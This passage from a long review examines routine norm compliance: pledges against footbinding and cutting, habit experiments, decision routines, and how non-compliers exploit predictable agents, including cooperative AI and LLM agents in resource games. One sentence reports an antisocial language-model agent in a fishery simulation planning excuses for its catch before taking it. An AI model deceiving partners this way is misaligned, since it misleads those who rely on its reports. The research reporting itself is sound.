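A calculation with invented numbers shows why such a pledge could work with few members. Suppose a good marriage is worth 10 to a family, and the harm from binding a daughter's feet, mostly her suffering, counts as 3. A bound daughter is certain to marry, so her family gets 7. A family that stops alone can expect 10 multiplied by the share of families that would accept its daughter, so stopping is worthwhile only if more than 70% would. But families that sign the pledge can marry their children to one another, and each then gets 10, even if they are only 5% of the population, provided there are enough suitable matches among them. The pledge separates a small group from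 the rest, much as Ellison's circle lets a new convention spread from a few neighbours.

Mackie proposed that similar pledges could end infibulation, a severe form of female genital cutting in which the vaginal opening is narrowed. His case relies heavily on how suddenly footbinding ended after lasting so long. This pattern is consistent with a convention, but the models of De and colleagues show that other reasons for conforming can also produce it. China was also changing in many other ways at the time, and officials and missionaries campaigned against footbinding. The history alone doesn't show how many families would have stopped without a pledge.

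Efferson and colleagues (2015) directly tested the convention account of cutting in *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm*. If families cut their daughters mainly because other families do, nearly every family in a community should do it or nearly none should. In the communities they studied in Sudan, cutting rates instead varied continuously from one community to the next, and families that cut their daughters lived alongside families that did not.

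This is strong evidence against the simplest version of Mackie's account, in which all families have similar preferences and a pledge by enough of them leads the rest to stop. It is weaker evidence against a mixture of motives. Suppose that in one town 40% of families would cut their daughters whatever others did, 30% never would, and the remaining 30% do what most families do. The rate could then be stable at either 70% or 40%. If other towns had different mixtures, their rates would differ too, and a survey of many towns would find no clear gap, even though 30% of the families in this town act as they do only because most others do the same.

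In this town, a public pledge could lower the rate of cutting from 70% to 40% but no further, because the remaining families would not be afraid of switching alone. They might have internalized the norm and believe that cutting is right, or they might never have questioned it. Researchers can't distinguish conviction from routine by surveying cutting rates, but the two call for different responses. Learning about the medical harm might lead a family that has never thought about the custom to reconsider it, while a convinced family might already know about the harm and accept it.

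### Tradition and climate

Giuliano and Nunn (2021), in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, examine whether people hold on to tradition less if their ancestors lived in changeable conditions. Their reasoning resembles the break-even calculation but applies to generations instead of decisions.

One study measures how much the climate varied from one generation to the next, over many centuries, in the places where a population's ancestors lived. People today whose ancestors lived in more variable climates say tradition is less important to them. Long-standing practices, such as those concerning marriage and women's work, have also persisted less among them. The same pattern appears among children of immigrants to the United States and among Indigenous populations of North America, where fewer people speak the traditional language in populations whose ancestral climates were more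 variable.

The evidence from immigrants' children makes the result more convincing, because they grew up in the same country and share many present conditions. But climates were not assigned to populations at random, and a variable climate may also have affected how wealthy a population became, how often it moved and whom it traded with. Any of these could have weakened traditions. Giuliano and Nunn account for many such differences, but a study of this kind cannot rule out others. Survival may also have biased the sample. Whitehead and Richerson's simulated populations sometimes died out because everyone copied their elders when a large change came. If real populations died out in the same way, the most tradition-bound societies in variable climates may have left few descendants to answer surveys.

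Danger and variability can have opposite effects on norms. Szekely and colleagues found that higher risk strengthened norms, whereas Giuliano and Nunn found that a less predictable environment weakened attachment to tradition. These findings are compatible because a constant threat makes it more valuable for people to act together, while a changing environment makes it less likely that what they did together in the past is still right.

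Giuliano and Nunn's measures also provide little evidence about how long individuals take to adapt. A person who values tradition may still drop a particular custom quickly once it becomes harmful, and a practice may persist because of lock-in even among people who care little for tradition. It is also unclear how the effect of an ancient climate could last so long. Belloc and Bowles calculate that differences between populations would fade within a few generations if parents alone passed them on. If both results are right, schools, religious institutions or neighbours' expectations must have helped preserve the attitudes that Giuliano and Nunn trace to the climate.

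## What habit research shows about slow adjustment

Surveys and historical records seldom show why a particular person keeps up an outdated practice. Habit researchers can come closer to identifying the cause because they train an action themselves and then choose when it stops being worth doing. In their main method, the *outcome-devaluation test*, participants know about the change and act alone, which rules out ignorance and lock-in as explanations. If they still perform the action, routine is the most likely remaining cause.

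### Making a reward worthless

The psychologists Adams and Dickinson developed the test with rats:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenters make the food unattractive. They let the rat eat its fill, or they make it feel sick after eating.
3. The rat returns to the lever, which no longer delivers anything, and the experimenters count its presses.

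In the last step, the lever must deliver no pellets. If it still delivered the unpleasant pellets, any rat would soon learn from experience to stop pressing. Without them, a rat presses less only if it combines its knowledge that the lever produces those pellets with its knowledge that it no longer wants them. Moderately trained rats press less, but extensively trained rats keep pressing, which researchers call a habit. Keramati and colleagues set out to explain this pattern with their model.

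The test shows whether an animal keeps performing an action after it no longer wants the outcome, but it doesn't measure how long the animal takes to adapt. Outside the laboratory, the action would keep producing bad pellets, and the rat would eventually stop. The result is also ambiguous, since an animal may persist because its habit is strong or because its control over the habit is weak.

### Five attempts to overtrain people

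Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009), in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, found the same pattern in people. Participants saw abstract images, each indicating that a certain key could earn them a certain snack. Sixteen people trained for one day and 15 for three days. They then ate one of the snacks until they no longer enjoyed it. Afterward, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, but the three-day group kept pressing.

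De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried five times to show that extra practice makes people less flexible. They calculated that 16 participants would be enough to detect an effect as large as the one Tricomi and colleagues had found, but tested 43 to 74 in each experiment.

| What participants did | Training compared | How the action lost its purpose |
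|---|---|---|
| Pressed a pedal to avoid an electric shock | 2 or 33 trials per signal | Experimenters disconnected one electrode |
| Pressed a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | Experimenters removed one earpiece |
| Pressed a key to win coins | 32 or 160 trials per signal | Some coins now lowered the score |
| Pressed a key for sweets or corn chips | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses | Participants ate their fill of one snack |
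| Pressed a key for sweets or popcorn | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses | Participants ate their fill of one snack |

None of the experiments showed that more training strengthened habits. In the shock experiment, participants cut their responses on the disconnected side by an average of 74 percentage points and kept responding on the other side. One comparison in the noise experiment hinted at an effect after 48 trials, but people trained for 96 trials were as flexible as those trained for four. In the last three experiments, the data were about four times as likely if extra training made no difference to flexibility as if it did.

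Participants in the popcorn experiment also took a faster test, in which each image appeared for only 0.8 seconds. They pressed about 22 times for the snack they wanted and fewer than three times for the other, regardless of how long they had trained. Yet the people who had trained for three days agreed more strongly that they had pressed "without having to consciously remember to." An action can evidently feel automatic and still respond to a change. Someone who says she follows a norm without thinking may therefore drop it more quickly than her description suggests.

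The training in the five experiments may have been too short to form habits. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took an average of 66 days to form a new habit, with a range from 18 to 254. A driver has years of practice at stopping for red lights. Three of the experiments also offered a choice between two responses, which may have prevented habits from forming, since rats stay flexible when they have such a choice.

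*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that people who trained longer on a phone game in their everyday lives responded less to devaluation. But the most engaged players, who practised most and collected the most rewards, were more likely to stay flexible. Repetition may therefore produce rigidity mainly in people who have stopped paying attention.

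Other attempts to strengthen habits failed. *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress* found that neither five times as much training in a single session nor a distracting task affected them.

### When people still want the reward

*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) describes two more studies that found no effect of training. A team led by Gera repeated Tricomi and colleagues' experiment in a brain scanner, as in the original, and a team led by Pool ran a larger study at several sites. Gera's result makes it less likely that the scanner explains Tricomi's finding, though its noise might have made people less able to control their habits.

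In both studies, most participants did not press less for the snack they had just eaten, even after only one day of training. Both teams concluded that the task creates habits so quickly that two more days of training add little.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that some participants still wanted the food, which they could save for later. Participants might also have pressed because they thought the researchers wanted a high score, or because they were bored. To rule out these motives, Vázquez-Millán's team used money instead of food and made one of the outcomes a loss. Most of their 107 participants then stopped pressing for the loss, again regardless of training. Those who continued were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. In the data from the two earlier studies, too, people were more likely to persist if eating the snack had put them off it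 less.

A practice that looks worthless to an observer may still have some use for the person who keeps it up. Dutch drivers, for example, may have stayed at 120 km/h to save fuel. Anyone counting obsolete norms could therefore include some that are still useful.

People may also keep doing something because they still have enough reason to, even if that reason has weakened. Some experiments keep the reward the same but reduce how much it depends on the action. If a key press raises the chance of a reward by 60 percentage points, and the experimenters lower this to 30, the participant should keep pressing as long as it takes no effort. Persistence suggests a habit only when pressing no longer affects the chance of a reward. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* makes this point about earlier work, and its own experiments also found no sign that training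 had made people's behavior habitual. Similarly, continuing to follow a norm isn't by itself evidence of habit if the norm is still worth following, as it was in Szekely and colleagues' experiment after the risk had fallen.

### Answering before there is time to think

People may form habits that they normally suppress. Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation* by giving people too little time to suppress their habits.

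Twenty-two participants learned which of four keys to press for each of four unfamiliar letters, and practised this 4,000 times over four days. The experimenters then swapped the correct keys for two of the letters. Without time pressure, participants needed an average of 44 trials to master the new arrangement. The same people needed 40 trials after minimal practice with a different set of letters, so the four days of practice had caused no measurable lag.

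The next test controlled how long participants had to prepare. They heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key on the fourth. The letter appeared at an unpredictable moment, up to 1.2 seconds before that tone. With less than 0.3 seconds to prepare, participants could only guess. With 0.3 to 0.6 seconds, they often pressed the old key, and with more time they mostly pressed the new one. In the first 0.3 seconds after an accurate response became possible, the old key's share of responses was 25 percentage points higher after four days of practice than after minimal practice.

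Hardwick and colleagues explain this as a race. The letter automatically makes the old response ready at time *A*, and deliberate control replaces it with the new response at a later time *B*. Both times vary from trial to trial. If a person has to respond at time *t*, the probability that she presses the old key out of habit is

P(*A* < *t*) × P(*B* > *t*).

Suppose, for illustration, that *A* averages 400 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 50, and *B* averages 550 with a standard deviation of 100. A person who has to respond at 450 milliseconds then presses the old key about 71% of the time, compared with about 7% at 700 milliseconds. She has the same habit and knows about the change in both cases, but with the extra quarter of a second, the habit rarely shows.

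These results put a size on what a habit saves and loses. Practice made participants 81 milliseconds faster from the first day to the last. After the swap, they needed 155 milliseconds longer to prepare the right response to a changed letter than to an unchanged one. If *T* is the number of responses before the swap and *N* the number afterwards until the new response is equally well practised, the time saved exceeds the time lost when

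81*T* > 155*N*.

The old arrangement therefore has to last only about twice as long as it takes to practise the new one. This estimate is rough because some of the 81 milliseconds came from getting used to the task in general. It also leaves out errors. Pressing the wrong key in a laboratory is harmless, but a driver who presses the wrong pedal may crash. More practice with the old arrangement makes such errors more likely, because the old response is ready sooner.

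Other laboratories have replicated the main finding several times. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) tested whether time pressure would also reveal habits in the older devaluation test. Over six sessions, participants practised contacting four organisations, some by phone and some by bicycle, to earn points for a character called Sam. One group then learned that two of the organisations had changed how they wanted Sam to contact them. With the least time to prepare, this group chose the right method 64% of the time for those two and 89% for the others. The gap narrowed as they got more time.

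A second group learned that Sam had grown bored with one kind of reward, so they should stop contacting the organisations that provided it. They followed this instruction on about 83% of trials even when they had very little time, and more time did not improve their performance. Hesitation explained part of their success under time pressure, because hurried participants also failed to respond about a fifth of the time when they should have. When the analysis corrected for this, habits weakened slightly with more time, but far less than in the first group.

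Haste may thus disrupt replacing an action more than giving it up. If this applies to norms, a driver who has to treat a red light as a four-way stop should relapse more often than a man who only has to stop wearing a hat. Long practice could remove this difference by making actions harder to give up. Rafei and colleagues describe an experiment by Du and Haith in which overtraining made it harder for people to hold back a response, but only for associations they had learned long before, such as A with 1 and B with 2.

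Rafei and colleagues also found that participants forgot what their actions were for. They could name the reward linked to each organisation 93% of the time at the start, but only 79% of the time after six sessions of practice. Once the researchers excluded two participants who had done the opposite of what they were told, people who remembered less tended to respond more habitually. Forgetting like this is one way a habit could become disconnected from its goal, because a person who no longer remembers why a norm exists is unlikely to notice when that reason no longer applies.

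Time pressure does not always make people rely on habits. In an experiment with 60 people, *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* found that participants held a habit back when it conflicted with their goal and relied on it when the two agreed. Some laboratory habits also depend on participants not trying very hard. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reported inflexible responses within about an hour, but in its first experiment the researchers had to exclude around half of the participants. A small penalty for errors reduced exclusions to about 30% but made the effect of overtraining slightly less reliable.

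### Decisions after the payoffs change

In experiments on *decision routines*, people get used to choosing a certain option, and then the payoffs change. These experiments are closer to the situation of following an obsolete norm than tasks that involve pressing a key in half a second, because those tasks are unlike most decisions about norms.

In *The Pros and Cons of Expertise* (1998), Betsch, Haberstroh and colleagues had people make repeated decisions about acquiring and disposing of things in a computer simulation. Some participants repeated a routine until it was strong, while others formed only a weak one. Conditions changed a week later. Although participants were not rushed and could see reliable evidence that their routine no longer worked, those with strong routines took longer to abandon them than those with weak ones.

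This is a direct measurement of an adaptation lag. The lag increased with practice, as it does in Keramati and colleagues' agent but not in EMIL-I-A. In the break-even calculation, *L* should therefore grow with *T*, at least up to a point.

Yet the participants with strong routines did not do worse in the long run. Betsch and colleagues think their greater experience made up for the delay. The break-even calculation has no term for this benefit, but one could be added. Suppose a practised person takes ten decisions longer to switch and loses 1 point on each. If she then earns 0.1 points more per decision because she knows the task better, she catches up 100 decisions after switching. The benefit depends on her experience still being useful after the change, as a driver's feel for traffic would be when the traffic lights fail.

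Time pressure matters for these slower choices too. Betsch, Brinkmann and Fiedler (1998), in *When prior knowledge overrules new evidence*, trained people to prefer one option and changed the payoffs a week later. With plenty of time, participants' choices matched the new payoffs almost perfectly. With less time, participants tended to return to the old option, although they still adjusted how they made decisions to suit the time available. The relapses that Betsch's group reported in 2004 fit the same pattern.

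The two experiments from 1998 seem to disagree about people who are not in a hurry, since strong routines delayed them in the first but hardly affected them in the second. Perhaps the evidence was easier to read in the second. If each problem states what every option is worth, participants can see that the routine choice is worse before choosing, but if they have to work this out from a run of results, a strong routine gives them a reason to doubt the first few.

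That doubt is often justified. *Has the World Changed?*, an experiment in which participants get used to choosing the best of four decks of cards, points out that routines protect people from overreacting when results vary by chance. Suppose a norm works nine times out of ten, and after a change it fails nine times out of ten. An agent that drops the norm after one failure will give up a good norm after ten decisions on average. An agent that waits for three failures in a row makes this mistake about once in 1,110 decisions, and it still needs fewer than four decisions on average to react to a real change. A short lag may therefore be worth having even if deliberation takes no effort.

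People can also form routines about how to decide. One person choosing between two shares might look only at the most reliable indicator, while another adds up everything she knows about both. Bröder and Schiffer (2006), in *Adaptive flexibility and maladaptive routines in selecting fast and frugal decision strategies*, examined how people keep such a strategy after it no longer pays. A person who does this still deliberates, because she compares the options each time, but she compares them in an outdated way. For example, a town council might carefully judge every application to build a shop by the number of parking spaces, years after most customers have stopped driving.

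The distinction between routine and deliberate compliance is less sharp than it looks, because deliberation also follows routines. Simple strategies may also save little effort. *Challenging some common beliefs* (Bröder and Newell, 2008) questions the usual claim that strategies that weigh all the evidence take much more mental effort than those that do not.

Egidi and Narduzzo (1997), in *The Emergence of Path-Dependent Behaviors in Cooperative Contexts*, studied pairs who kept a shared routine. Either partner may persist out of habit or because of lock-in, where switching alone would spoil the other's next move. Letting the partners talk before a round would help to separate these explanations. If they agree to change and then do so, they had been waiting for each other. If they agree and one of them slips back, habit is the better explanation.

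### Stale popcorn and a strike on the Underground

Habits outside the laboratory depend heavily on place. In a study by Neal and colleagues (2011), summarised by de Wit and colleagues, people who said they had a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn when they were in a cinema. In a meeting room, the strength of their habit did not predict how much they ate.

The popcorn was equally stale in both places, so the people in the cinema probably weren't eating it for the taste. A familiar setting can keep an outdated behaviour going, and moving to an unfamiliar one gives people a chance to reconsider it. By the same reasoning, a company that wants to abolish a pointless morning meeting might do so on the day it moves to a new office. However, the study relied on people's own reports of their habits, and de Wit and colleagues caution that people have only a limited ability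 to observe their own habits.

Commuting provides an example of a different failure. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2017), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, studied London commuters who had to find another way to work during a strike on the Underground. Some kept the new route after the strike ended. Presumably their old route had been worse, and they had not known it.

Neither sanctions nor lock-in can explain this, because nobody minds which line a stranger takes to work, and a route usually gets worse as more people choose it. These commuters didn't know about the better route, so habit wasn't overriding their knowledge, whereas in Hardwick's experiment it was. They had stopped searching, or had never searched much. The old route may also have been worse from the start, rather than made obsolete by a later change.

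People can lose time by keeping to a routine instead of searching for a better one. Suppose a commuter makes 400 trips a year, and trying an unfamiliar route once is likely to take her five minutes longer. If the route has a 5% chance of saving her two minutes on every later trip, her expected saving over the year is about 40 minutes, or 35 after subtracting the time lost on the trial. She should try it, and probably several others. But each morning she faces the same likely five-minute delay, so she keeps to her usual route, arrives at work on time, and never learns whether another route is faster.

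The strike had the same effect as the occasional check in the break-even calculation, except that commuters did not choose when it happened. Such disruptions may also be useful to groups. For example, when a power cut forces drivers to take turns at a junction, they find out whether they need the traffic lights.

### Where the comparison with norms breaks down

Habits of the kind that Hardwick and colleagues exposed appear within about a second. They can explain why a driver brakes at a red light after an officer has waved her on, or why people held out a hand to shake in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. They are a poor explanation for customs that people have months to think about, such as binding a daughter's feet. Nothing in these experiments suggests that an informed and unhurried person keeps an old response for years.

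Reduced search can last much longer, since a commuter may take the wrong train for decades. It also resembles how Martens's drivers glance more briefly at familiar signs and how Epstein's agents shrink their samples. If routine compliance causes long delays, it probably does so mostly by keeping people from learning about alternatives, and much less by overriding what they know.

Nearly all of these experiments leave out other people's reactions. Nobody expected the participants to press a key, and nobody would have reproached them for stopping. People do react when someone breaks a norm, which makes the devaluation test much harder to carry out. Suppose following a norm is directly worth 3 to someone and also spares her a reproach that she would count as a loss of 2. A change then turns the direct benefit into a loss of 1. She still gains 1 by complying, so her persistence isn't evidence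 of habit. To test for habit, an experimenter would have to remove the reproach as well and convince her that it was gone. Even then, she might comply out of conviction. She would behave exactly like someone with a habit, even though she had thought about the norm and decided to keep following it.

Other people can shorten or lengthen a lag. A passenger who says "you can go" gives the driver a reminder that a lone participant in a laboratory has to produce for herself. But a driver who brakes out of habit gives the drivers behind her a reason to think that the light still counts, whereas nobody else learns anything when a participant presses the old key. If enough people slip, each may take the others' slips as support for the norm. Habit experiments cannot detect this effect because they test people one at a time.

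Simulated agents differ from people in other ways. EMIL-I-A can internalize a norm after ten identical decisions, while the people in de Wit's experiments remained flexible after 160 trials with the same signal. EMIL-I-A also loses the old routine when it drops a norm, whereas Hardwick's participants still prepared the old response first after they had learned the new keys well. A person who has returned to deciding each time whether to comply may therefore relapse when she is in a hurry, and a group that has abandoned a norm may briefly return to it in a crisis.

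Language-model agents have no obvious counterpart to this race between two responses. An experimenter could limit how much text the agents write before acting, which would at least restrict their deliberation. If the agents then went back to an old norm, the behaviour would look like a human relapse, but the cause might be an outdated instruction in the prompt. The experimenter could fix that at once by deleting the instruction, which isn't possible with a driver's habit.

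## How non-compliers exploit routine compliance

An agent that follows a norm by routine acts predictably and doesn't check whether its partner follows the norm too, so a non-complier can exploit it repeatedly. In a habit experiment, by contrast, nobody benefits when a participant presses an outdated key.

Suppose the shops in a village let customers take goods and pay at the end of the month, and one shopkeeper does this by routine. A customer who never pays can come back every week, because the shopkeeper hands over the goods without looking up what he owes. If she checked her ledger before each sale, she would refuse him after the first unpaid month. The norm is still useful, since most customers pay and the credit brings in trade, so she has no adaptation lag. But she loses money to him for as long as she keeps to the routine.

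### Adding exploitation to the break-even calculation

An agent with an adaptation lag loses something once per change. An agent that meets non-compliers loses something every time it meets one, even if conditions never change. Let *q* be the share of encounters that are with non-compliers and *e* the loss in each. Routine is then worthwhile when

*k*(*T* − *n*) > *dL* + *qeT*.

Like the original condition, this extension is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published model. With *k* = 0.02, *d* = 1, *L* = 50, *n* = 10 and *e* = 1, routine is worthwhile only if *T* exceeds 2,510 decisions when everyone complies, or 5,020 when 1% of encounters are with non-compliers. At 2%, routine is never worthwhile, because the agent loses as much to non-compliers as it saves by not thinking.

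Long stable periods therefore no longer guarantee that routine is worthwhile. If conditions stay the same for 100,000 decisions after a change, the agent loses 50 to its lag and, at *q* = 1%, another 1,000 to non-compliers. Routine can be worthwhile only if *qe* is less than *k*, however rarely conditions change.

The calculation assumes that a deliberating agent avoids the whole loss, but often it can't. The shopkeeper, for example, can't use her ledger to identify a new customer who doesn't intend to pay. If deliberation would catch only half of the non-compliers, only half of *qe* counts against routine, and a share of 2% raises the required *T* to 5,020 instead of ruling routine out. If deliberation would catch none of them, exploitation drops out of the comparison, as lock-in does.

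The share of non-compliers may also grow if others see them doing well and copy them. Bear and Rand's model includes a similar pressure, since an agent that cooperates by intuition in a one-shot game loses to a partner that deliberates and defects.

### Deaths in a simulated queue

A simulation of queueing suggests how much harm a mixture of compliers and non-compliers can do. *Noe* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2021) compares four societies of 400 agents. Each agent loses one unit of health per step and dies when it has none left. The agents get food from a shop that serves eight at a time, and the norm is to queue. An agent that jumps the queue gets food sooner but may make others wait longer.

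| Society | What its agents do | How often they followed the norm | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | Always queue | Always | 55 |
| Anarchy | Jump the queue when they cannot get food | 22% | 82 |
| Sanctioning | Learn from rewards and punishments whether to queue | 88% | 169 |
| Noe | Also consider emotions and likely consequences | 99% | 54 |

The sanctioning society took about 1,500 steps to establish the norm, compared with about 100 for the Noe society. According to Tzeng and colleagues, some agents in the sanctioning society took advantage of others that had learned the norm faster, and many agents died before everyone had learned it. Twice as many agents died in the sanctioning society as in the anarchy society, even though they queued far more often. This makes sense if the main danger is waiting while others push in, since an agent that lost its place in the anarchy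 society could push in too.

When there were no non-compliers, about as many agents survived in the obedient society as in the Noe society, even though only the Noe agents considered whether to queue.

The simulation is not a controlled test of exploitation, because every society contains only one type of agent and the published results do not break down deaths by how fast agents had learned. The sanctioning agents also ignored severe consequences such as starvation, and this could have caused some of the deaths. A direct test would put a few queue-jumpers into the obedient society and count the deaths among each type.

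The averages for the sanctioning society are also misleading. Its agents had the best average health and waited less than three steps on average, compared with about nine in the obedient society, presumably because so few agents were left to feed.

### People who exploit cooperative machines

In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) report nine experiments in which almost 2,000 people played one-shot games for money with either another person or an AI agent. In their Trust game, the first player can either end the game, giving both players 30 points, or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player either shares, so both get 70, or takes 100 and leaves the first with nothing. The table shows how often participants cooperated in the main experiments.

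| Game | With a person | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Reciprocity, final decision | 43% | 22% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% |

Participants expected AI agents to cooperate about as often as people, so mistrust doesn't explain the difference. In Stag Hunt, a player who lets down a cooperative partner also lowers her own payoff, and the difference there was small enough to be due to chance. In Reciprocity, the final decision comes after the partner has taken a risk for the participant's benefit. Participants who kept everything for themselves felt less guilty when the partner was an AI agent.

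At these rates, a person who always trusts the second player can expect about 53 points, well above the 30 she would get by ending the game. An AI agent that always trusts can expect only about 24, so it loses about 6 points per encounter by following the norm.

People do not treat machines this way everywhere. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), Karpus, Shirai and colleagues repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan and compared them with 604 people from the earlier experiments in the United States. In Japan, 56% of second players shared with an AI agent and 66% with a person. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 42% cooperated with an AI agent and 41% with a person. An AI agent that always trusted would have earned about 39 points in Japan, so the routine would have been to its advantage there.

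Japanese participants who had exploited an AI agent rated their guilt at 2.5 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, while Americans rated theirs at 0.7. Guilt may therefore protect routine compliers, at least where people feel it towards machines. Japanese participants may still have exploited AI agents slightly more than they exploited people. Among those who knew or expected that their partner would cooperate, 61% cooperated with AI agents and 69% with people, but this difference could be due to chance.

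In *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, a statement from LMU Munich, where much of this research took place, the philosopher Ophelia Deroy warns that people will exploit a robot they know to be "cooperative no matter what." The experiments show that many people are willing to exploit a machine, but not that they learn to do so because it is predictable. Each person played only once, and the AI agents cooperated as often as people had, not always.

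*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on that point. In the study, 1,152 people played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a new partner each round, and exchanged messages with that partner before each choice. Some knew they were playing with language-model agents that aimed to help them. These agents consistently cooperated and kept their promises, but people cooperated with them significantly less than with other people. "Fair" agents, which balanced their own interest against the common one and occasionally broke a promise, received about as much cooperation as people did.

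This result is consistent with the idea that unconditional cooperation invites exploitation. But the fair agents also wrote different messages, so their broken promises may not explain it. People may also dislike dealing with machines for other reasons. In all five games in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people made choices that reduced payoffs when their partner was an AI. One was a coordination game, where players presumably gain nothing by letting a partner down.

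### Cutting in on cautious cars

Self-driving cars avoid collisions and don't compete for gaps, so other drivers may learn that these cars will make room. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, looked for evidence of this in recordings from Waymo's cars. They found 706 cases of a driver cutting in ahead of a Waymo and 3,172 of a driver cutting in ahead of another human driver nearby. The median gap was 7.58 metres ahead of a Waymo and 9.57 metres ahead of a human driver. Among cases at similar speeds, the gaps were 7.51 and 9.25 metres.

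They also cite a field experiment by Soni and colleagues, who found that people accepted smaller gaps around a self-driving car and attributed this to its defensive driving. Wang and colleagues mention evidence that human drivers are more likely to deny the right of way at junctions to self-driving cars than to one another.

Other findings fit exploitation less well. Only 9% of cut-ins ahead of a Waymo left less than 5 metres, compared with 14% ahead of human drivers. If drivers were cutting in as closely as a Waymo's caution allowed, these very close cut-ins should be more common ahead of a Waymo. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that the Waymo's braking may prevent such short gaps, or that drivers may have correctly learned that a moderately short gap is safer ahead of a car that brakes reliably. Drivers who reason this way still benefit from the Waymo's caution but may not think they are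 being unfair.

Alhuraish and colleagues interpret the higher relative speed of drivers cutting in on a Waymo as support for the idea that drivers exploit Waymos. By their definition of relative speed, however, the typical driver was moving 7 km/h faster than the Waymo behind, so the gap would have been growing. The recordings last only about nine seconds each and do not show whether a driver had learned from earlier encounters with Waymos.

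The loss per encounter also appears small. In the two seconds after a cut-in, the Waymo's speed typically fell by 2.4 km/h and a human driver's by 1.4 km/h. If the extra delay is the only loss, *e* is so small that drivers could cut in often without making the cautious routine unprofitable. A higher risk of crashes would change this.

### Selfish newcomers among language-model agents

One selfish agent can be enough to ruin a group of cooperative language models. *Social Priors* (2026) placed an agent trained to be antisocial among four others that could sustain a shared fishery on their own, and none of these groups lasted the full 12 months. In one run, the antisocial agent planned excuses for its catch before taking it. Such an agent is harder to detect than the one in *The Subtle Art of Defection* (2025), which was instructed to be openly selfish, because its partners would have to check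 both how much it took and whether its reasons were true.

Taking more than others expect isn't always harmful. In Gupta and colleagues' fishing simulation, when the lake had plenty of fish, groups of smaller models often survived longer if they started out selfish, because the altruistic norm left some groups too little to eat.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest results on routine. Six agents start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, they keep whatever they haven't contributed. Otherwise, they lose it all with probability *p*. An equal share of the target is 2 per round. Copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed exactly 2 in every round in 99.7% of cases, whatever the risk, even when *p* was zero and contributing could not help anyone. Their behaviour looks like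 routine compliance, although the experiment doesn't show how they arrived at it.

Groups of six such agents always reached the target. When Huynh and colleagues replaced one of them with another model, Qwen3-235B, only 11 of 30 groups reached it. Qwen3-235B usually contributed its share for nine rounds and nothing in the last. The other agents had left no margin, so a shortfall of 2 units made the group fail.

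Qwen3-235B usually harmed itself too. At *p* = 0.9, an agent that contributes its full share keeps 20 units for certain. If it skips the last payment and the group fails, it has 22 units but a 90% chance of losing them, so it can expect only 2.2, slightly more than the 2 its partners can expect. In groups made up only of Qwen3-235B, the agents skipped the last payment just as often when the group needed it as when it didn't. The model was apparently responding to the round number, so one agent's routine can defeat another's without any intention to exploit it.

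Some models took advantage of generous partners. Grok 4.20 contributed far more than its share, and GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 units instead of 20 when placed with five copies of Grok 4.20.

Whether non-compliers spread depends on whom they are compared with. Huynh and colleagues simulated populations in which agents copy models that earn more. When the whole population was one group of six, the agent that contributed least always earned more than its partners, so copying favoured Qwen3-235B. At *p* = 0.9, groups then reached the target 47% of the time, versus 76% when models were chosen at random. In a population of 30 that formed groups at random, copying favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk.

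The larger population protects compliers because most of them avoid the damage. If one of the 30 agents is Qwen3-235B, each of the others has only a 17% chance of being in its group, while Qwen3-235B is always in it. This protection fails when the non-complier doesn't share the harm, as with a queue-jumper or a customer who doesn't pay.

Agents that reason more may also cooperate less. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, cooperated less in public goods games. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) found that eight of nine models defected almost every time in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. So the same kind of agent can be a dependable complier in one game and a non-complier in another, and *q* may be hard to predict. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Du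 and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to measure the harm directly, by varying the share of selfish strategies in a large population and recording how well all the agents do.

### Routines that stop after a defection

A routine can have exceptions. The shopkeeper could give credit to everyone except people with an unpaid bill. She would have to keep track of who has paid, but she wouldn't have to weigh up each sale.

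Suppose an agent meets each non-complier *M* times and stops cooperating with it after the first defection. It then loses *e* once instead of *M* times, but it pays *m* per decision to keep track of its partners. If it loses nothing more after it stops, the condition becomes

(*k* − *m*)(*T* − *n*) > *dL* + *qeT*/*M*.

With *q* = 2%, *M* = 10 and *m* = 0.005, a conditional routine is worthwhile only if *T* exceeds about 3,860, whereas an unconditional routine would never be worthwhile. Over a long stable period, the agent uses a quarter of the saved effort on monitoring and loses another tenth to first defections, so it keeps 65% of the saving.

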